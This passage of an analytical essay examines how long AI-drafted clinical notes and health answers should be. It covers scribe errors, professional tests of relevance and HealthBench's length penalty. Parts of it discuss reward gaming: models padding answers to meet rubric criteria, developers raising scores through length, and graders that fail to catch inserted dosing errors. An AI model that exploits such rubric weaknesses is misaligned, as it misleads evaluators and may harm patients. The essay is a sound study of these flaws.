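Doctors at Davis edited less, changing a median of 9% of the words and leaving 14.9% of the notes untouched. The vendor supplied these figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors, which suggests that the length of a signed note depends heavily on who signs it.

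A low rate of editing could mean that the drafts were good or that doctors didn't have time to improve them. One clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues complained, "AI is long. We're pressed for time." Others described trimming repeated plans, details of little use and small additions that had built up. In simulations, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. Many would write a short note themselves in less time.

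Not all drafts need cutting. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at a Melbourne hospital of a scribe designed for emergency care. The scribe's 248 drafts had a median length of only 168 words, and doctors added 18,140 words in total while deleting 2,274. The drafts plus the net additions come to about 6,000 words more than the reported total for the final notes, but doctors clearly added far more than they deleted.

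The team also found that 722 of the doctors' 872 additions (83%) contained information that was already in the transcript. Most of the additions were therefore details the scribe had available but left out, whereas a coverage reward would encourage it to include them.

The kinds of edits also show that length is only part of the problem. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 edited notes at Irvine from two vendors' scribes. They counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements, each of one or more words. Clinicians most often changed details of tests and orders, symptoms, medicines and diagnoses, for instance replacing "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose in milligrams. They also condensed long paragraphs into lists, and shortened or removed social details that were secondary to the visit.

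Shortening a draft may not improve every measure of its quality. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a research system that interviews patients and drafts a note and a patient message for a doctor to approve. Its notes were wordier than those of the human clinicians in the study and took longer to read and edit. Many of the doctors' edits made the notes more concise, but an independent panel found no significant improvement in the quality of care after editing, including the appropriateness of the diagnoses and plans.

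That result covers decisions but not how easily the next doctor can find them. The study does question whether a preference for brevity still makes sense when AI writes the notes. Brevity may matter less if software also reads the notes, but the supervising doctors still read the drafts themselves.

The same study provides some evidence on AI-drafted patient messages. The supervising doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. The plan needed editing most often, followed by the patient message and the assessment. In one example, a doctor lengthened the message by adding safety advice. The finding about reading time concerns the notes, so it doesn't show whether longer messages take patients or doctors more time.

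### Omissions and inventions

Long drafts can still lack important information. At Davis, doctors checked 356 draft notes from their own visits and found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real statements that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The doctors counted as an omission anything they would have included in a note written without AI, so the 18% partly reflects personal preference.

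The clinicians at Irvine often missed "pertinent negatives", symptoms whose absence bears on the diagnosis. In the note about the man with the cough, "no fever" would be one. A scribe might leave it out because nothing happened, but keep a lively story about his new job. That draft would have poor recall and poor precision, like the copied notes from the Oregon intensive care unit.

Reviewers may also undercount omissions. *For the record* points out that finding an omission means noticing something that isn't there, whereas an invented statement is at least on the page. A fluent, detailed draft could make omissions even harder to notice by seeming complete.

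Estimates of invented content vary widely. Reviewers in the Suki study reported it in 31% of AI notes, but also in 20% of notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings. The physicians' rate suggests that some of the statements counted as invented were misunderstandings or reasonable inferences. In a Gold Coast survey, 47% of responding clinicians reported seeing invented content, but that figure doesn't measure how often it occurred.

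In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked more systematically for errors in 565 notes by three commercial scribes. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, and a filter kept the 5,898 that seemed important. Two other models then tried to refute each of these. The 618 that survived affected 31.3% of notes, but the share ranged from 28% to 97% of sampled notes depending on how strict the standard was.

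Fox and colleagues found that in telephone consultations, where no physical examination was possible, scribes wrongly presented parts of the patient's history as examination findings. A likely explanation is that the note template had a section for an examination and the model filled it in. Doctors under the old billing rules had a financial reason to fill in such a section, but a model may do so just because the heading is there.

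Most of the drafts in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so current products may make fewer errors. But how much a note should contain would remain unsettled even with better models, because clinicians disagree about it.

### Time and money

Scribes save some writing time, though usually not much. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to a control group. Nabla reduced time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the change with DAX Copilot was too small to distinguish from zero. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably reduced the effect.

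MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) describes a larger study in *JAMA* of 8,581 clinicians. Those with an AI scribe spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* adds that they saw half a patient more each week and brought in $167 more a month. The 16 minutes are time saved in writing notes, and a longer note could still take each reader more time.

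If scribes also raised payment per visit, health systems would again have a financial reason to prefer complete notes. The best evidence comes from a study of 1,565 physicians by Holmgren and colleagues, which Wolfe and Welsh summarise. Physicians who adopted a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price medical work) a week. That was worth about $3,044 a year per physician, and insurers did not reject more claims. But they also saw 0.80 more patients a week. An ordinary office visit is worth more than one unit, so the extra visits could account for much of the increase. The totals don't show whether the scribes moved visits to higher billing levels.

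Clinicians edit drafts with payment in mind. Some at Irvine added details about severity, counselling and options they had discussed but not chosen. One said that the more detail a note has, "the more coding and billing we can do". A neurosurgeon made sure the history listed the earlier treatments that an insurer required before approving an operation. Such additions can be medically useful, but payment gives doctors a reason to make them even when they aren't.

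### How well scribes fit the prediction

Rewarding scribes for coverage should make their drafts more complete but longer. The Suki comparison and the heavy cutting at Irvine fit that prediction. So do the physicians' complaints about length in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, although some of those physicians valued the fuller record. The short drafts in Melbourne and the low scores for thoroughness in the *Annals* study do not fit. Wordiness is common but not universal among deployed scribes.

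A scribe could omit details even if it was trained with a reward for coverage. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the medical model trained with the strong grader still failed more than half of the presence-based criteria by weight. But wordy drafts also have simpler explanations. Conversations contain a lot of repetition and small talk, and a general-purpose model without information about the next reader has little basis for leaving things out. To find out whether training with a coverage reward makes scribes wordy, researchers would need to compare a model's drafts of the same visits before and after that training.

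Clinicians' edits could be a more suitable training signal. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses edits to AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays to improve the models that write them. It separates edits that most clinicians would make, such as correcting a diagnosis, from personal ones, which may reflect a clinician's style or how much information they prefer to include.

A model that learned from all of doctors' edits could pick up one doctor's taste for detail or another's billing habits. It would also learn nothing from surplus text that a busy doctor left in place. But if developers discarded every edit that reflects a doctor's own threshold for what to include, they would lose some of the evidence about what to leave out.

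## How professions define what belongs in a document

A doctor's edits to a scribe's draft reflect one person's view of what a note should contain. Professions also have shared rules about what to include, which students learn and courts apply in disputes. The rules below come from medicine and American securities law, and most are precise enough for a grader to apply to a single statement.

### What a clinical note is for

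*Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century* (Kuhn, Basch and colleagues, 2015) sets out the position of the American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in internal medicine. The College holds that a record should mainly support patient care, and should tell the patient's story "in as much detail as is required to retell the story". The paper describes a good note as a brief and accurate synthesis rather than a transcript of the visit.

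A grader could test this by giving the note to a colleague who has never met the patient and asking what was wrong, what the doctor did and why. A statement belongs if removing it would make the colleague's account wrong or incomplete. By this standard, the order for a blood test belongs in the note about the man with the cough, but last year's cholesterol results don't.

Kuhn and colleagues warn against excessive documentation, but they don't count text needed for legal defence, regulation, quality measurement or billing. In 2015, those requirements could have justified most of the sixty-statement note.

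Frayha (2025), in *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes*, proposes a stricter exercise in which students and doctors write the shortest note that still communicates the essential elements of the patient's story. A note would pass if removing any statement would lose one of those elements, much like Cooper's minimal set of sentences. Writing on paper used to help keep notes short, because nobody expected a handwritten note to run to several pages.

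Frayha does not report a trial of that exercise, but cites a study in which medical students had a lesson on note-writing and used a shorter template that imported little data. Their notes were 35% shorter than a control group's and took less time to write. The notes were also more accurate, up to date, organised and comprehensible, all qualities that the PDQI-9 covers. Because the students got both the lesson and the template, the study doesn't show whether one or both helped.

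### Pertinent negatives

A doctor can't list everything a patient does not have, but should record pertinent negatives, the absent findings that change the likely diagnosis. Michigan State University's *Oral Case Presentation Protocol* tells students to include normal examination findings only if they relate to the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain the patient's symptoms.

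Loyola University Chicago's *Pertinent Positives and Negatives* is a written exercise based on the same idea. Students list at least three reasonable diagnoses and put each finding under the diagnosis it bears on. For a patient with chest pain, "no sweating" goes under acute coronary syndrome (a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart), and the absence of a friction rub (a scraping sound) goes under pericarditis (inflammation around the heart). Students may not add highly unlikely diagnoses just to fill the list. Doing so would make it easy to justify almost any finding.

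As a grading criterion, this would require every absent finding in a note to make a named, plausible diagnosis more or less likely. For the man with the cough, "no fever" counts against an infection, and clear lungs count against pneumonia. "No joint pain" would fail the criterion because it doesn't affect the likelihood of any plausible diagnosis.

Researchers can sometimes measure how much a negative finding matters. According to *The rational clinical examination. Does this adult patient have acute meningitis?*, 99% to 100% of adults with meningitis have at least one of three signs: fever, neck stiffness or an altered mental state. The absence of all three practically rules the disease out. Only about half of patients with meningitis have a headache, so its absence is much less informative.

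The effect on the diagnosis depends on a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of people with the disease who lack the finding / share of people without the disease who lack it

Multiplying the odds of the disease by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of meningitis at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and half of patients with other illnesses have none of the three signs. The ratio is then at most 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the chance falls to about 0.2% or less. If half of patients with other illnesses have no headache, the ratio for "no headache" is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the chance stays at 10%. The three absent signs are most informative together, so a grader that judged each statement separately might undervalue them.

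A routine list of normal findings doesn't depend on any diagnosis. Kuhn and colleagues complain that billing rules replaced thoughtful lists of pertinent findings with phrases such as "ten point review of systems was negative". That phrase is short, but the reader can't tell from it which symptoms the doctor asked about. Yet the reviewers for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* counted all fourteen body systems as documented when doctors wrote that all other systems were negative. Physicians quoted in Health Data Management's *EHR Clinic Notes Need to Be Redesigned* thought the review of systems had little value for patient care.

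Some doctors would leave out pertinent negatives too. In MDedge's *Pertinent Negatives*, a paediatrician argues that lists of them mainly satisfy lawyers and payers, and waste the time of colleagues who already know how thorough the writer is. But the paediatrician's own sample note, about a child with an ear infection, records a clear chest and no vomiting or diarrhoea. The argument is stronger against long lists than against a few relevant negatives, and it doesn't apply when the reader is an emergency doctor who has never met the writer.

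### Putting the assessment and plan first

Doctors traditionally write notes in SOAP order: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. The APSO format keeps the same text but moves the assessment and plan to the top, so a hurried reader sees them first. If the long note about the man with the cough used this format, a doctor who stopped after twenty statements would probably see the change of drug, although the note's coverage score would be the same.

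HealthExec's *EHR notes with less clinical information increase physician efficiency* describes a test in which 16 primary care physicians used four note designs under a time limit. They worked faster and more accurately with the three APSO designs than with the SOAP design. Judging by the headline, the designs may also have differed in how much information they displayed, so the order of the sections may not explain the whole improvement.

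The format is practical on a large scale. *Successful implementation of APSO notes across a major health system* reports that 94% of the outpatient notes and 79% of the inpatient notes reviewed in early 2014 used it. *The evolution of office notes and the electronic medical record* argues that APSO's designers meant it for daily hospital notes, where the patient's main concern rarely changes overnight. In an office note, the patient's own account may deserve to come first.

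### Structured handovers

When one hospital doctor hands patients over to another, the reader and the task are unusually clear. I-PASS, a scheme for these handovers, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a trial in the children's units of nine hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions. After the programme began, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The trial had no control group, but harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed (from 3.0 to 2.8), which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier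 to treat.

The trial tested structure and training, not brevity. Doctors attended a workshop, practised handovers and received feedback. Spoken handovers took about as long as before (2.4 and 2.5 minutes per patient). Researchers checked written handovers for nine elements, including allergies and medication lists, and all nine became more common. Coverage improved along with safety, which suggests that a list of required content can help when it is short and chosen for a particular reader.

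However, better coverage does not guarantee better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handovers and found that eight of nine elements had improved 18 months later, but readmissions and complications had not changed significantly. A handover affects those outcomes only indirectly, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

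### Materiality in securities law

American companies face a similar problem when they ask shareholders to vote. The main legal test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire the rest. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement, which explains a proposal before a vote. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement omitted facts that it considered material, meaning important enough to require disclosure.

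The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low and required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important" in deciding how to vote. The shareholder must be likely to give the fact real weight, even if it could not change the vote.

The Court worried that under a lower threshold, fear of liability would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A coverage reward creates much the same incentive. The Court therefore narrowed the omissions that could lead to liability. It did not penalise trivial additions, so a cautious company could still include them. The equivalent for a rubric would be to delete the minor criteria without adding a penalty for length.

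The test also depends on what the reader already knows. A material fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. Northway complained that the proxy statement did not identify National's president as chairman of TSC's board. But the statement did disclose National's 34% stake, and that five of TSC's ten directors, including National's president, were National's nominees. Given those disclosures, the Court did not consider the missing title important enough to rule the statement misleading without a trial. It would have done so if the statement had omitted the stake and the nominees. By the same reasoning, the second medication list in the long clinic note would not be material.

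Other facts were harder to judge. TSC's shareholders were to receive warrants, or rights to buy National's shares. The warrants traded at $5.25, but an investment bank had valued them at about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium offered to holders of common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies calculated 14%, using earlier share prices. The Supreme Court left the question of whether shareholders had been misled in a way that mattered to be decided at trial.

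Companies would have preferred a numerical rule for what to disclose. *The "Reasonable Investor" of Federal Securities Law* (Rose, 2017) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission rejected their quantitative approach in 1999, and that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused fixed tests for fear of giving companies a roadmap for fraud. *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (Proskauer, 2011) describes one such case, in which a drug maker argued that reports of side effects were material only if statistically significant. The Court was guarding against something like reward hacking, but without a fixed rule, companies can't be sure what they may safely omit, which gives them some reason to disclose too much.

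### A reader, a decision and a judgment

To apply any of these tests, a grader has to know who the reader is and what they have to decide, then judge whether a fact is relevant to that decision. Shimane University's *Case Presentation Basic Expressions* gives medical students a short version of the test: "Is this necessary for your clinical decision making? If so, how?" The second question is especially useful for grading because answering it requires naming the decision.

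| Test | Reader | Decision | A statement belongs if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retelling the story | A clinician new to the patient | How to continue care | Without it, the reader's account of the case would be wrong or incomplete |
| Pertinent negative | A clinician considering the diagnosis | What to test for or treat | It makes a named, plausible diagnosis more or less likely |
| I-PASS | The doctor taking over | What to do during the shift | It conveys severity, the essential history, a task or a contingency plan |
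| Materiality | A reasonable shareholder | How to vote | The reader would probably give it weight, considering what else they know |

Whether a fact is relevant can depend on the reader. Washington University's *Oral Presentation Algorithm* (2022) tells trainees to omit allergies from a spoken presentation unless they affect the plan. That may suit colleagues on a ward round but not a pharmacist. The man's preference for morning appointments matters mainly to whoever books them. If a criterion says only "includes only relevant information", the grader has to guess which reader the writer had in mind.

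A relevance test can also make a document longer. The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted details that affect how a colleague interprets or later manages a case. One complained that a scribe might write "fractured wrist" without giving the fracture's location or the type of surgery.

### The case for thorough records

These tests work best when the writer knows who will read the document and why, but people consult medical records for decades, often with questions the writer could not have foreseen. The appendix operation is useless to a doctor treating a cough, but it is one of the first things an emergency doctor will need to know if the same man arrives four years later with pain in the lower right of his abdomen.

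Courts also have good reasons to want detail. Kuhn and colleagues note that courts trust an unaltered record written at the time more than a doctor's or a patient's memory. A note explaining why a doctor rejected a diagnosis can help defend the doctor, or give an injured patient evidence of a mistake. Insurers want evidence that the care they pay for took place. One oncology clinician told Guo and colleagues that billing for a consent discussion required listing everything, in much more detail than anyone would naturally say to a patient. Frayha argues that notes can become shorter only if outside parties like these relax their demands.

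*Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* explains that coded records rarely show when a doctor looked for a disease and did not find it. Researchers therefore can't distinguish patients without the disease from patients whom nobody checked. A routine negative finding could resolve this, even if it is useless to the next doctor, but only if the doctor who recorded it actually asked the question or did the examination. Frayha warns that templated examination notes may not reflect what happened in the room, and a negative finding recorded without a check would mislead researchers as well as doctors.

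Clinicians can make a similar mistake. Kuhn and colleagues observe that doctors often assume a patient does not have diabetes if it is missing from the problem list. An omission can then have the same effect as a false statement, and omissions were already the most common error in the Oregon intensive care notes. Training a model to be brief could make them more common.

The case for including any single statement in a clinical note is strong, because reading it takes a few seconds and omitting it might, on rare occasions, lead to a death. But the same reasoning justifies hundreds more statements, which together can hide the ones that matter. Still, the evidence that accurate but unnecessary text harms patients is mostly indirect, so developers should be wary of accepting many more omissions in return for shorter notes.

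### A complete record and a selective note

A writer can serve both kinds of reader by keeping two documents. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article about neurology notes, recommends putting the detail specialists need in a collapsed section or a linked page, where it won't overwhelm a general reader. Kuhn and colleagues want software that lets clinicians write something once and reuse it with a tag showing its source. The appendix operation would then appear in a surgical history that an emergency doctor could open, but not in the note about the cough.

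A complete record needs a high β because nobody can predict what its readers will search for, while a visit note needs a lower one. Grading both with a single rubric would probably reward the wrong things in at least one of them.

This arrangement suits stable facts such as operations and vaccinations, if someone keeps the lists up to date and readers know where to look. It is harder to apply to what a doctor learns during a visit. If the man says he has no chest pain, that answer may go unrecorded unless the doctor puts it in the note. An AI scribe's transcript could preserve it without lengthening the note, but would miss examination findings that nobody says aloud. Guo and colleagues also mention unresolved questions about liability and how long to keep such material.

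Payers and courts would also have to accept the second document as evidence. Kuhn and colleagues recommend changing billing requirements so that payers accept accurate notes written for clinical purposes. As long as reviewers rely mainly on the visit note, doctors have a reason to keep putting everything in it.

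## A health benchmark that puts a price on length

At least one benchmark already penalizes length. OpenAI's HealthBench grades answers to health questions against rubrics, and long answers tend to score higher. OpenAI therefore reports a second score, which falls with every character over 2,000 and rises with every character under. Both scores are public, so readers can work out what the length adjustment rewards and what it misses.

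### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a member of the public or a health professional. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly, and HealthBench Consensus is a subset of 3,671 with criteria that physicians agreed on. A separate set, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations with clinicians.

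Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is a ratio:

score = total points of the criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points available

A negative result counts as 0. In one of their examples, from a test of their own company's medical assistant, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help.

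The assistant mentioned fluids but met neither of the other positive criteria. It earned 7 points and lost 10, for a total of −3 out of 25, so its score was 0. An opening sentence about calling the emergency team would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68.

The deduction in this example is for an omission, so a model can avoid it by writing more. Negative points therefore don't reliably indicate an absence-based criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues count 76.1% of HealthBench's weight as presence-based and 22.5% as absence-based, which is more than twice the absence-based share of the RubricHub rubrics in their training experiment. One of HealthBench's seven themes covers whether an answer has too little detail or is too wordy.

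Long answers still have an advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a report on two models released that month, acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria and that developers can use length to raise scores artificially.

### The charge for each character

The correction is a straight line:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, and for HealthBench Hard it is 0.0000784. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, 500 extra characters lower the score by 1.47 points on Professional, 3.92 on Hard, 2.99 on the full HealthBench, and only 0.20 on the Consensus subset.

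OpenAI set these length penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how scores changed with length. Each penalty is therefore an estimate of how much extra text usually raises the score. It roughly cancels the gain when a model's additions meet criteria at the usual rate, but a model whose additions meet criteria more often still raises its score by writing more.

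The length penalties do not measure how long the text takes to read. The penalty on HealthBench Professional is about half that on the full benchmark, yet a clinician would take as long to read the same paragraph on either.

Because the line continues below 2,000 characters, answers shorter than that receive a bonus. By the formula alone, an empty answer would gain 15.7 points on the hard set, where GPT-5.3 Instant's unadjusted score was 17.8. Deductions for omissions might offset some of that gain. The bonus matters little when OpenAI compares finished models, but it could matter a lot if a developer used the adjusted score as a training reward.

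### What an addition has to earn

On the clinician set, adding 500 characters raises the length-adjusted score on average if the expected gain from the added text exceeds 1.47 points. With twelve equally weighted criteria, each is worth 8.3 points, so the addition needs only an 18% chance of meeting one. On the hard set, it would need a 47% chance.

The two notes about the man with the cough show how much the price matters. Suppose each statement takes 80 characters, so the short note has 800 and the long one 4,800. With the coverage scores from the first section, the results are:

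| Charge per 500 characters | Short note | Long note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.47 (HealthBench Professional) | 78.5 | 91.8 |
| 2.99 (full HealthBench) | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| 3.92 (HealthBench Hard) | 84.4 | 78.0 |

At the clinician price, the long note still scores much higher than the short note, although 48 of its 60 statements earn no points. The short note scores higher only at the highest price.

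A better note than either would keep the short note's ten statements and add the three it lacks, about allergies, smoking and family history. At the clinician price, those three earn 25 points and lose 0.7 for length. A writer who knew the rubric would choose this note at any of the prices.

A model in training has to guess which statements will meet a criterion, and the length penalty determines how likely a statement must be to meet one to be worth including. On the clinician set, an 80-character statement raises the expected score if it has more than a 2.8% chance of meeting one of the twelve criteria. On the hard set, the threshold is 7.5%. The sentence from the first section, with its one-in-twenty chance, would therefore raise the expected score on the clinician set but lower it on the hard set.

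Rubrics in the clinician set have far fewer than twelve criteria. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) count an average of 2.16 per question, against 11.45 for HealthBench. If a rubric has two equal positive criteria, meeting one is worth 50 points, which equals the length penalty for 17,000 characters. Few additions will meet either criterion, which may be why the penalty OpenAI measured is low. But when a response may have missed one, a model can add a lot of text to try to meet it and still score higher if it succeeds.

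### Raw and adjusted scores

The August report gives these results:

| Set | Model | Raw score | Adjusted score | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 | 1,922 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 55.0 | 1,514 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.7 | 53.3 | 1,567 |
| Hard | GPT-5.5 Instant | 21.3 | 22.9 | 1,794 |
| Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.1 | 31.4 | 1,450 |
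| Hard | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.9 | 28.7 | 1,523 |
| Consensus | GPT-5.5 Instant | 94.6 | 94.7 | 1,919 |
| Consensus | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3 | 95.5 | 1,511 |
| Consensus | GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.6 | 94.8 | 1,553 |
| Professional | GPT-5.5 Instant | 40.7 | 38.4 | 2,775 |
| Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.6 | 54.0 | 2,894 |
| Professional | GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.8 | 44.1 | 2,920 |

OpenAI describes Sol as 3.6 points better than GPT-5.5 Instant on the full HealthBench. The raw scores differ by only 1.2 points, so two thirds of the improvement comes from writing about 400 fewer characters. Luna, the smaller model, has a slightly lower raw score than GPT-5.5 Instant, but its length-adjusted score is 1.9 points higher.

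Whether those are real improvements depends on whether readers value brevity as much as OpenAI's length adjustment implies. A patient may well prefer an answer that is a fifth shorter and covers nearly the same points. But someone who sees only the adjusted score can't tell a model that covers more from one that writes less, so it helps that OpenAI publishes the raw scores and lengths too.

Sol's raw score on the clinician set rose by 15.9 points while its answers became slightly longer, so shorter answers don't explain its much larger gain there.

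OpenAI has since published HealthBench results for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It revised those results on 22 September 2026 because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

### How one developer responded

The length penalty gives developers a reason to shorten their models' answers. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe in detail how they did this. Their medical assistant passes each question through a series of Gemini models. Some look up evidence, others reason about the case, and the last two write and check the answer.

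Answers averaged 4,383 characters in the version they submitted to HealthBench Professional. They then told the writing model to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the checking model to trim the main text to 3,000. They instructed both models to cut filler, preambles and needless headings, but never drug doses, time windows, warning signs or possible diagnoses.

The average answer length fell to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272 with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the rise mainly to the smaller length penalty. They also conclude that the limit did not make the answers lose any of the clinical specifics in the rubrics.

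Their own figures suggest otherwise. Adding the charge back to each score, on a scale of 0 to 100, gives:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 61.66 | 62.72 | +1.06 |
| Length charge | 7.01 | 2.32 | −4.69 |
| Implied score without the charge | 68.67 | 65.04 | −3.63 |

If the answers had met the same criteria as before, the score should have risen by about 4.7 points. It rose by 1.1, so the shorter answers apparently lost about 3.6 points on the rubric criteria.

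The size of the loss is uncertain. About 80 answers scored zero in each version. If the scorer raises negative scores to zero answer by answer, shortening those answers may have saved no points, and the implied loss would be nearer 3 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also estimate a standard error of 2.3 points for each score, so chance could explain the small reported gain and perhaps some of the loss. Some of the lost points may also have been for communication rather than clinical facts, since the rubrics cover both.

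They cite the fall in zero scores from 83 to 80 as evidence that nothing was lost. But an answer can stop meeting a criterion without its score dropping to zero, and a smaller length penalty can raise a score above zero even if the content hasn't improved.

Scores from the other grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, support the view that something was lost, falling from 0.6771 to 0.6585. (A footnote in the paper reverses these figures, but the paper's tables and discussion both describe a fall.) It is unclear whether the Gemini scores include the length penalty. The implied loss is about 6.5 points if they do and 1.9 if they don't.

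These results don't show that shortening the answers was a mistake. By the estimate above, the deleted text had earned about 1.1 points per 500 characters, less than the 1.47-point penalty for that length. Answers became 36% shorter and lost about 5% of their unadjusted score, which many clinicians might find acceptable. But nobody asked clinicians, and the 5% loss could reflect a missing contraindication.

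### Whether graders reward length itself

A penalty per character makes most sense if graders favour long answers just for being long. If they reward only the criteria an answer meets, length roughly tracks how much the answer covers, and the penalty also applies to text that deserved its points.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how answer length affects scores on a Chinese medical benchmark by asking two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. The median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other. Scores rose by an average of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's length penalty for the full HealthBench, though the two look close, because a Chinese character carries more meaning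 than a letter.

A model asked for detail adds content as well as characters, and Zhao and colleagues point out that their estimate combines the two effects. It shows that prompting for detail raises scores, but not how much of the gain comes from each.

They also used the estimate to adjust the scores of ten models. The ranking stayed the same on questions based on real laboratory reports. On simpler written cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 to 40.7 and lost second place to Kimi-K3. Most differences between models on this benchmark therefore had little to do with length.

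In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tried to separate length from content. Six versions of two models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six graded all the answers against the official marking guidance. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the grader.

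But of the two models, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, and their average scores were almost the same (0.868 for Sonnet and 0.875 for Luna). At the highest effort setting, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538. Lin concludes that longer answers to a question score well because they tend to cover more of its criteria, and that a wordier style does not raise the score.

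That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The two models differ in ability as well as style, so a preference for length could have hidden a difference in quality. The questions were also exam questions, and most had an official answer, so extra material had little room to affect the grade.

A more direct test is to add irrelevant text to an existing answer. Farrow and colleagues cite a study that did this on HealthBench and found that irrelevant additions affected scores far less than reversing the meaning of a sentence. However, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that relevant material that no criterion mentioned raised scores substantially in medicine. Graders probably don't reward length itself, but a lenient grader may reward text that merely sounds relevant.

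For a developer, the result is much the same in practice, because covering more criteria also takes more space. The length penalty deducts points for the space a model's guesses take up, but it doesn't make those guesses more accurate.

### False statements that leave the score unchanged

A length penalty also does little against errors. Farrow and colleagues took answers written by OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one medical error into each without changing the rest. The errors were of thirteen types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

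The most common result was a tie between the two versions. The team measured how well the rubrics distinguished the two versions using AUROC, which here is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench's rubrics reached 0.599, and HealthBench Professional's were barely better than chance. Ties were also the most common result on HealthBench with two other graders.

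Rubrics detected an error mainly when a criterion stated the fact that the error changed. On HealthBench, the original scored higher than the version with the error in most pairs for only three of the thirteen error types. Incorrect doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, though the clinicians largely agreed that these could change a patient's care.

Suppose a criterion for the man with the cough requires the note to say that losartan replaced lisinopril. A note with "losartan 500 mg" instead of "losartan 50 mg" would still meet it. The length penalty for the extra zero is 0.003 points on the clinician set, the same as for an extra comma.

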